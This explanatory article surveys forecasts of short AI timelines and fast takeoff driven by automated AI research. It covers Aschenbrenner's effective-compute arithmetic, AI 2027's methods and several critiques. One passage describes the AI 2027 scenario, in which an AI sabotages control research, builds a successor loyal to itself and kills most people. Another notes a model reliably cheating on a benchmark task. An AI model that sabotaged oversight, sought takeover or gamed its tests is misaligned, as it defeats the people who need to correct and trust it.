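# Short AI timelines with fast takeoff through automated AI research

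## The claim and the terms it uses

Since 2024, a number of researchers and forecasters have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do AI research within a few years, including writing the code, running the experiments and, in time, deciding which experiments are worth running. They also argue that once AI can do this, progress will accelerate so sharply that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, will follow within months or a few years.

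The idea has spread well beyond its first advocates. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that produces years of advances in months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The group considers the evidence preliminary and in places mixed, but strong enough to justify preparing now. The scenarios that made the idea famous also include dates.

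A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasts for levels that sound similar can differ by decades. In a 2023 survey cited in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months to a few years.

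Neither short timelines nor fast takeoff implies the other. AI could take over research coding by 2028 and still need another fifteen years to reach superintelligence, because the labs lack the chips to test all the new ideas. Or AI might not take over research coding until 2045 but then reach superintelligence within weeks, because the world would by then have an enormous stock of computing power for it to run on.

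In simulations by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027 (2025), some takeoffs last months and others stall until more hardware arrives. Early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur together in these simulations because some of the same assumptions drive both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, is unsure about that correlation. Part of him thinks a late arrival would bring an extremely fast takeoff, because so much computing power would have accumulated and the first successful methods would use it wastefully. So a string of strong benchmark results can rightly shorten someone's timeline without changing their view of takeoff.

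### How labs make a model, and then a better one

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, starts as a large neural network that learns to predict text. This training adjusts the network's internal numbers using an enormous body of data, and can last three months or more. In post-training, the lab makes the text predictor useful by training it further on worked examples and problems with checkable answers, and by teaching it to use tools.

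Meanwhile, researchers test ideas for the next model. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month in which most of a project's compute (its computing power) goes into one big training run and teams of researchers share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to catch bugs. Ideas that do well go on to larger tests and eventually into the big run.

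Once a model exists, the lab can run as many copies as its chips allow, and these copies are the workforce in the argument. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On an AI research benchmark, models use around 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the estimate counts as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten. By comparison, the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that an expert-level model needs no more computing power to run than the models of 2026, and that OpenAI uses all its capacity for research and none for paying customers.

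Labs can improve the next model through hardware, by using more or better chips, or through software, by improving the algorithms, data and training methods that turn compute into ability. AI could help with both, but software improvements take effect much sooner. A lab that finds a better method can use it in the next experiment, and the improved model can be back at work on research almost at once. A better chip design has to be manufactured, and then someone has to build the data centre, which takes years. In 2021, Kokotajlo himself overestimated how quickly new chip factories would open, and nearly all of them ran late. He acknowledged the error when Collier (2026) went through his predictions with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

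This is why most of the argument is about a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and training methods keep accelerating AI progress while computing hardware stays roughly fixed.

Hardware and software progress are hard to separate cleanly. A way to run an existing model with less compute helps immediately, but an improvement that only works in a new large training run has to wait for that run. Some software gains also appear only at scale. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, gives a large gain only when a lab has plenty of compute. Researchers have measured software progress in years when hardware was also growing fast, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have depended on that growth, as Chan and colleagues point out.

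### Effective compute, multipliers and time horizons

Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it combines both sources of progress in one measure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, reports that the compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year, slightly more than one order of magnitude (OOM), or factor of ten. The paper estimates that effective compute grew by five or six OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four years apart, excluding gains from post-training.

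The software part of these calculations is uncertain. Chan and colleagues use a newer estimate in which training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. That is more than sixfold a year, twice the older figure.

The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. If a lab makes as much software progress in one week with AI as it would have made in five weeks without it, its multiplier is 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude significant compute growth from both sides of this comparison. The multiplier therefore covers only software, and overall progress speeds up by less. AI 2027 had a multiplier of 1.5 by early 2026, as co-author Eli Lifland recalled in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). At the growth rates above, that raises the yearly software gain from threefold to about 5.2-fold and does not change hardware growth.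 Effective compute then grows about 23-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold, which is only about a fifth faster in OOMs.

Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the researchers or engineers themselves. Engineers who report that AI has doubled their output are reporting labour uplift. It is larger than the progress multiplier that results, because AI doesn't speed up every part of a project equally. If a project needs six days of coding and four days of waiting for experiments, a labour uplift of 100 in coding cuts the total from ten days to just over four, making the project about two and a half times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a larger gain, about 5 times from a 100-fold coding speed-up, because a lab that could code so quickly would rearrange its work around it. The AI Futures Project has since renamed the progress multiplier "AI R&D uplift" (R&D is research and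 development), which makes the two quantities easier to confuse.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires a higher success rate. The standard measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

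Chan and colleagues report that the horizon, as METR measures it, at first doubled roughly every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. A one-hour horizon has to double a little over seven times to reach a working month of about 160 hours, which takes under two years at the newer pace and more than four at the older one.

### From Good's machine to the scenarios

The statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. This reasoning does not determine how fast the explosion would be. It also starts from a machine that already surpasses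 humans, so it does not cover the years just before such a machine exists.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, had a long dispute about those years. Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have built a slightly worse one that would already transform the economy.

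In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a tenth of the effect on the world. An AI could also read its own code, copy itself and experiment on the copies, which no human can do. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until everything changed at once. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas people building AI will optimise for that, so usefulness should climb more smoothly. Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance. He granted that evolution differs from engineering, but said that this alone gives no reason to expect a smooth curve.

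Tom Davidson, then working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast the speed of takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He started from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated when training runs would be large enough for human-level AI, and added the effect of AI that can do part of AI research before it can do all of it. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do 100%, and guessed that the second would need 10,000 times the effective compute of the first. He estimated that automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up progress about 1.3-fold, and automating 40% about 1.8-fold. He gave roughly a 50% chance that takeoff would take under three years and a 25% chance that it would take under one year. He thought superintelligence would probably arrive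 less than a year after takeoff ended.

A fast takeoff doesn't require a sudden jump. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the continuous slope doesn't make the descent any safer.

Davidson's figures also depend heavily on how takeoff is measured. If it is measured from 20% to 100% of AI research, instead of cognitive work in the whole economy, his chance of a takeoff under three years falls from about 50% to about 30%, because he expects AI to take over research earlier than other work. He also distinguished what AI can do from what people let it do. He thought that if AI has the goals its makers intend, people might take ten years to hand over work that AI had become able to do in three. His fast takeoff did not depend on a short timeline, since with his settings the model put human-level AI at 2040. According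 to the AI Futures Project, updating the model with the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then moves that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Kokotajlo contributed the year-by-year scenario. For *What 2026 looks like* (2021), he wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 assuming that history was true, and continued this way to 2026, when useful AI assistants finally arrive in his story. He meant to continue to the end of the story, but OpenAI hired him a year later and his public speculation stopped. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, as Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

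By then Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, had published *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), a series of essays that reaches similar dates by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute. Alexander also mentions L Rudolf L's and Josh C's earlier scenarios. *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's sequel, came out in April 2025. In its detailed story, AI takes over coding at a leading American company in early 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year, though most of its authors expected events to take longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published a month earlier, relies on the same mechanism but focuses less on dates than on what happens when a century of technological progress arrives in a decade. The AI Futures Project published its joint model of arrival and takeoff in December 2025 and *AI 2040: Plan A* in 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite on international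 agreements to pace AI development.

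## Situational Awareness and a decade of progress in a year

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says it did so because he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company treated as a leak. According to The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he responded by founding an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he launched alongside the 165-page *Situational Awareness*. The fund gave him a financial stake in his forecast, though that doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is right. In September 2024, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson hosted him at a Stanford Digital Economy Lab seminar, *Situational Awareness* (2024).

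In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner extends existing trends to about 2027 and concludes that AI able to do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer is "strikingly plausible" by then. He calls this AGI, even if robotics comes later. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he imagines a lab running a huge number of copies of that AI, and expects them to do a decade of algorithmic research in a year or less.

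### Adding up the orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year. Together, they would increase effective compute by four OOMs, or 10,000-fold, in four years.

His best guess, however, is five OOMs, or 100,000-fold.

| OOMs of effective compute | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | Next four years at trend | His forecast to the end of 2027 |
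|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 4 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Reaching five OOMs requires compute growth near the top of its range. Aschenbrenner thought a training cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, enough for two OOMs, was very likely by the end of 2027, and one costing over $100 billion, enough for nearly three, was plausible. Part of the gap also comes from how the years are counted, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, closer to five years before the end of 2027 than four.

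He adds a third driver, "unhobbling", which means removing obvious obstacles that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Examples include letting a model work through a problem step by step before it answers and giving it a web browser. On METR's tests of multi-step tasks, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time as a raw text predictor and 20% of the time in the version OpenAI released. By mid-2024, better post-training and tools had raised the rate to nearly 40% with the same underlying model.

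Aschenbrenner expected further unhobbling to turn the chatbot into something like a remote colleague by 2027. It would absorb a company's documents as a new employee does, operate a computer, and work on one problem for far longer. In 2024 models could think coherently for a few hundred tokens. At his estimate of 100 tokens a minute for human thought, that is a few minutes' work. Millions of tokens would be several months' work, or about four orders of magnitude (OOMs) more thinking. In 2021 a researcher named Jones found that, in the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs of extra thinking could replace one OOM of training compute. If language models behaved like that, four OOMs of thinking would be worth about three of training.

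The dates are early partly because he thinks the growth can't last. Spending on a single training cluster can rise from millions of dollars to perhaps a trillion, but after that it can grow only as fast as the economy. Chip designers can specialise their chips for AI only once. He expected growth of more than ten orders of magnitude over the 2020s and much slower progress afterwards, so if AGI didn't arrive within five to ten years, it might be a long way off. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) rated three of the original's eight main predictions on track and one clearly wrong, with the rest undecided.

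Aschenbrenner saw data as a serious threat to the trend. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, and the public web, with duplicates removed, held about 30 trillion. He admitted that progress might stall for lack of data, but bet that labs would find ways for models to learn from practice, as the Go program AlphaGo had done by playing millions of games against itself. Trent Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, described this as faith that researchers would find a solution, and pointed out that most real tasks lack the clear winner that a game of Go has.

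The bet has since proved right in mathematics and coding, where models now generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, as Chan and colleagues describe. Much of AI research gives similarly quick feedback, but biology often doesn't, so Kannegieter's point about Go still applies there.

### What five orders of magnitude buy

To predict when an automated researcher will arrive from a count of OOMs, one also needs to know how much ability each OOM adds. Aschenbrenner estimates this by comparing models to students, though he calls such comparisons "difficult and flawed". He likens GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and infers that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a PhD.

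GPT-4 beat most high schoolers on the standard American school exams, but Kannegieter replied that a high schooler could also learn to drive, do arithmetic with long numbers and be trusted not to invent cases for a legal brief. Parts of his critique have aged badly, especially his unqualified claim that language models can't reason. Chan and colleagues report that by 2026 the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days. But he was right that a model's strengths and weaknesses don't match those of a child of any particular age. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph but had trouble counting to five. Preschoolers can count to five but can't write a paragraph, and they also learn from whatever happens to them, which GPT-2 did not.

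Using age as a scale has a further problem. Going from a 4-year-old to a 17-year-old in four years is about three times the speed of a growing child, as Aschenbrenner notes, and four more years at that speed gives a 29-year-old. But people change far less between 17 and 29 than between 4 and 17. The trend lines also don't show how many orders of magnitude separate passing an exam from picking a good experiment, which might be two or ten. His trends give a fair idea of how much effective compute a lab will have in 2027, but much less idea of what the lab will be able to do with it.

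Unhobbling is even harder to express in terms of compute. Researchers can measure ordinary algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old result, but for unhobbling the answer depends on which result they pick. Step-by-step reasoning was equivalent to more than ten times the compute on mathematics problems, and training on human ratings to more than 100 times when people judged which answers they preferred. These two figures can't be added together because they measure different things. Some gains, such as access to a web browser, have no equivalent in compute because a model can't get them from more training on text prediction.

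Aschenbrenner is aware of this and leaves unhobbling out of his five OOMs, although he guesses that it contributes about as much as compute. His conclusion still depends on unhobbling, because without it, five more OOMs might only produce what he calls "expert chatbots", which couldn't run a research project on their own.

### One hundred million researchers

In the second half of the argument, Aschenbrenner first estimates how much human thinking a lab's chips could do. He supposes that by 2027 a lab will have tens of millions of processors equivalent to Nvidia's A100, each costing about $1 an hour to rent. At the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, $1 bought about 33,000 tokens, so thirty million processors would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute produces 6,000 an hour. The chips could therefore do the thinking of roughly 170 million people, which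 he rounds up to 200 million. If the lab keeps half its chips for experiments, the other half could do the thinking of 100 million people.

The calculation assumes that an automated researcher will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did. Aschenbrenner defends this by noting that GPT-4 was cheaper to use in 2024 than GPT-3 had been at its release, even though GPT-4 is a far better model.

A lab can run fewer copies of a model and make each one think faster, but it loses some total output. Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a lab can trade k³ copies of a model for one copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, that means 125 copies for one that is 25 times as fast. He starts with 100 million workers and a model that already runs at five times human speed, and ends up with about a million workers at 100 times human speed.

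This seems to count the initial fivefold speed twice. If each copy already does the work of five people, 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies. Trading these for fewer, faster copies gives 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, with the combined output of 20 million people. The mistake changes the result by a factor of five, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

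He expects better algorithms to make the trade unnecessary. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, released a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast with similar scores on reasoning tests. Automated researchers would look for gains like that first. He therefore pictures 100 million of them, each working at 100 times human speed and finishing a year's work in under four days.

Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million researcher-equivalents, each working an eight-hour day. Aschenbrenner's 100 million work around the clock, so the range doesn't confirm his figure, even though it includes that number. Chan and colleagues' method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The table converts all the figures to eight-hour working days.

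| Estimate | Tokens a day | Tokens per researcher-day | Researcher-days of work, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, for 2027, half the chips kept back | 12 trillion | 48,000 | 250 million |
| Epoch AI, from human thinking speed | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Epoch AI, from tokens used on METR's tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues, central figure | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |
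| Chan and colleagues, range | 10 trillion | 50,000 to 5 million | 2 million to 200 million |

On this basis, Aschenbrenner's workforce is about twelve times Chan and colleagues' central figure and a little above the top of their range. The gap comes from the number of tokens each counts as a day's work, not from the supply of tokens. His supply forecast looks good, since by Epoch AI's estimate OpenAI alone was already producing 19 trillion a day in 2025. He bases his number for a day's work on the speed of a person's inner monologue, which he describes as a rough guess. Chan and colleagues' number is about ten times as high and comes from what models actually wrote. Theirs is the better measure, because a lab has to pay for the tokens a model needs, however quickly a human would have thought the same thing through.

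Even a hundredfold error in the headcount would weaken Aschenbrenner's argument less than one might expect, because he claims only a tenfold speed-up from a far larger increase in research effort. Leading labs had a few hundred researchers when he wrote, and he calls the jump to 100 million roughly a million-fold increase. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithmic progress adds up to five orders of magnitude in ten years, or in one year at ten times the pace.

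For a million times the effort to produce ten times the progress, each tenfold increase in the workforce has to speed up research by only about 1.5 times. If that relation held, a workforce 100 times smaller would still speed up research 4.6-fold and deliver the five OOMs in a little over two years. It is much less certain that the relation holds for workforces this large.

### The bottlenecks on his own list

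Aschenbrenner takes experiment compute to be the most important obstacle. A million times more researchers would still have the same number of chips to test their ideas on, and he agrees that this rules out an overnight explosion. But he argues that they could use the chips ten times better. On a 2027 cluster, they could run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year. They could also have a thousand copies check the code before each run, and colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would save a factor of three to ten on most projects. And they could learn to predict results, the way a senior researcher can tell an intern that an experiment isn't worth running.

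These savings are all plausible, but the tenfold total is his judgement rather than a measurement. It also depends on small experiments being a good guide to what works in much bigger models, and the evidence for that is mixed.

Aschenbrenner credits his friend James Bradbury with the best counterargument he has heard. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the labs make most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner answers that few academics were working on language models, that they didn't know the labs' methods, and that they can't copy themselves or think at 100 times human speed. He also cites a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute than OpenAI without pulling ahead. Academics might therefore lag for reasons other than compute, so the comparison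 doesn't settle much either way.

**Complementary tasks** are another possible bottleneck. If AI takes over 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon limits how fast the work gets done. Aschenbrenner accepts this for the economy as a whole, but his argument depends only on automating AI research. People do that research entirely on computers, and he thinks AI can eventually take over all of it. He expects the last tenth to be hard to automate and allows a couple of years for it. In this slower scenario, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by three times or more a year later, when over 90% of it is automated, and by ten times in 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence following by the end of the decade.

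He concedes that there are **limits to algorithms**. Another 25 OOMs of efficiency would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations, which is absurd. But five OOMs is about the gain of the previous decade, and the methods of 2024 still looked crude to him. Llama 3 used as much computation to predict "and" as to predict the answer to a hard question. Human brains learn from a tiny fraction of the data that models need, which also suggests plenty of room for improvement.

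The last obstacle Aschenbrenner considers is that **ideas get harder to find**, so 100 million automated researchers might be only just enough to keep progress at its present rate. He replies that algorithms had improved about 100-fold in four years while research staff at a leading lab had grown perhaps tenfold. He argues that keeping up the pace for another four years might take thousands of people, and that it would be a strange coincidence if it took exactly 100 million.

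The other worry is that progress would speed up briefly and then stall. Aschenbrenner answers this with the same figures. If a 100-fold improvement in algorithms lets the lab run 100 times as much research labour, and the next 100-fold improvement needs only ten times as much, progress sustains itself. Even if he is wrong about that, he thinks the initial jump in the workforce is large enough to bring many orders of magnitude of improvement before progress stalls.

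This is the weakest of his four replies. By his own trend figures, training compute also grew 100-fold in those four years, so the extra researchers probably don't account for all of the algorithmic improvement. This objection weakens his point about the initial jump less, since that point doesn't require progress to sustain itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the two claims separately. It first argues that the sheer number of automated researchers would make progress much faster, then considers whether progress would keep accelerating.

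### When extra copies stop helping

In his replies, Aschenbrenner still assumes that a lab can use 100 million researchers productively at the same time. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models share this assumption and that it is implausible. Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one paper. The growth models allow for diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still imply that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to try changes, see what happens and try again.

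AI research also has steps like these. Each stage of a training run can't start until the previous one finishes, and more chips allow more runs at once but don't make any single run shorter. The researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, which is harder when they are copies of one model and share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

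Aschenbrenner counts copying as an advantage, since a lab would train one automated researcher and then replicate it, and the copies could share everything they learn. Trammell agrees that this could bring a large one-time gain, but he claims that at any given time a lab can use only so many researchers at once, and that raising this limit is itself a research problem. He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Nobody knows where the limit lies for AI research. Trammell proposes finding out by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, for a fixed time and seeing at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate work.

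## How AI 2027 dated the first superhuman coder

The forecast behind AI 2027 starts from the length of tasks that models can already finish, whereas Aschenbrenner started from orders of magnitude of compute.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains a series of AI agents mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027, and China steals a copy the next month. Agent-3, the first superhuman coder, arrives in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, arrives in September. OpenBrain soon detects signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control.

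In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about those signs, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent models, and people later settle the solar system. The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful path from roughly the same starting point.

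Most of the AI 2027 scenario depends on the superhuman coder. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, then a part-time intern at METR, forecast its arrival in *Timelines Forecast* (2025). They define it as an AI that can do all the coding in AI research, such as implementing experiments, though it need not choose which experiments to run. The definition also requires that a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 copies for every human research engineer, with each copy finishing its tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The forecast assumes no delays from war, pandemics, regulation or serious supply problems.

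### Extending the time horizon

One of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends the trend in time horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes on METR's tests. To get a date from this, they needed to know how fast the horizon was growing and how long it had to be for a superhuman coder.

METR's long-run doubling time was seven months. At the time, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 3.5 months, but that estimate came from only a few models. On SWE-bench Verified, a separate coding benchmark, the doubling time was 2.5 months. AI 2027 used an estimate of 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to nine months.

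They disagreed much more about how long the horizon had to be. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to handle real projects that take top engineers about six months. But METR's tasks have clearer instructions and feedback than real projects, and the people who set the human times were competent newcomers to the code, not top experts. When such newcomers fixed problems in METR's own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular maintainers. Lifland therefore raised his requirement to ten years on METR's scale, with a range from one month to 1,200 years.

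Jurkovic's median estimate of the time horizon a superhuman coder would need was only about 1.5 months. Both forecasters count working time, at 2,000 hours a year. By the same measure, METR's human testers have a horizon of about 90 minutes, so an AI might outdo people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reaches a year.

They also had to choose a shape for the curve. With exponential growth, every doubling takes 4.5 months. With superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. Lifland gave each shape a 45% chance, while Jurkovic gave exponential growth 50% and superexponential growth 40%. Both gave a 10% chance to doublings that get slower. They expected acceleration partly because of the recent speed-up, and partly because the step from one-day to two-day tasks seems bigger for people than the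 step from one-month to two-month tasks.

Going from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's 1.5 months is an increase of about 1,000 times, or ten doublings. Going to Lifland's ten years is an increase of 80,000 times, or a little over 16 doublings. The first *n* doublings take 4.5 × *n* months on the exponential curve and 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months on the accelerating curve. The dates in the table count from April 2025.

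| | Jurkovic's requirement (1.5 months) | Lifland's requirement (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed | 10 | 16.3 |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months, January 2029 | 73 months, May 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months, September 2027 | 37 months, May 2028 |

The two requirements differ 80-fold. That costs 28 months on the exponential curve but only eight on the accelerating one.

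Lifland and Jurkovic then add about four months to their estimate, because the models in METR's tests were cheaper and faster than people but not by enough to qualify as superhuman coders. They subtract about a month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release.

The last correction, for AI speeding up its own research, is much larger. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. The speedup in early 2025 was about 1.1 times. In the model, half of all progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, so Lifland's 8.5 makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast. Both forecasters got a median of 2027 from many simulated runs that included this feedback and drew each quantity at random from its range.

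### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the other method, "benchmarks and gaps", which separately estimates the differences between a benchmark and a real job. The time-horizon method accounts for them all by requiring one very long horizon.

The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks from METR, such as writing scripts to train a model. The forecasters dropped two tasks, one because a model could do well by luck if it made enough attempts, and the other because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it. On the remaining five, the median human scored 0.66 after eight hours, and the best AI scored about 0.6 when allowed to keep the best of several attempts. The forecasters counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could score in eight hours. An S-shaped curve fitted to the record scores, with an assumed ceiling of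 about 2.0, reached 1.5 in 2026.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench couldn't replace an engineer at an AI company, because the benchmark's tasks involve little code and let the AI check its score at any time. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore listed the remaining gaps and estimated how many months each would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

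| Median months to close each gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only a vague description of the goal | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
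| Anything they had missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The medians of the totals are higher than these sums because each gap might be several times larger than its median but can't be less than zero. The simulation then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up the research along the way.

The biggest disagreement is about working without feedback. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. An agent that works by trying small changes and checking the score depends on that feedback much more than the experts do. Lifland had a similar worry, because he and others had repeatedly been surprised by how quickly AI improved on tasks that are easy to check, but had seen less effect on real work than they would have expected from those scores.

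The forecasters had some data on time horizons and falling costs, but the other estimates are mostly judgement. For large codebases, Lifland reasoned that the extra lines amounted to a fourfold increase in size, or two doublings at three months each. He then halved the resulting six months because nothing else about the tasks was getting harder.

### Later medians than the story

The two methods gave the following medians, with 80% ranges in brackets. The last row gives each forecaster's overall view, which also accounts for factors outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy.

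| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Overall | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The overall medians are all later than the story's March 2027. A superhuman coder couldn't arrive much before 2027 but might take decades, so the most likely single year comes well before the median. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to their website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

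By then Lifland had already changed the model. In May 2025, after suggestions from a critic, Peter Johnson, he moved his time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. Most of the change came from properly allowing for diminishing returns, as software improvements get harder to find. This added 13 months to the time-horizon median and eight to the other. Lifland also made acceleration more likely to begin at longer horizons, instead of fixing its probability at the start, which added another five months to the time-horizon median and took one month off the other.

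### The curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and argued that the model's basic structure had little to support it. The critique mainly targeted the accelerating curve. If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the start of 2029, when the exponential curve reaches a horizon of 1.5 months.

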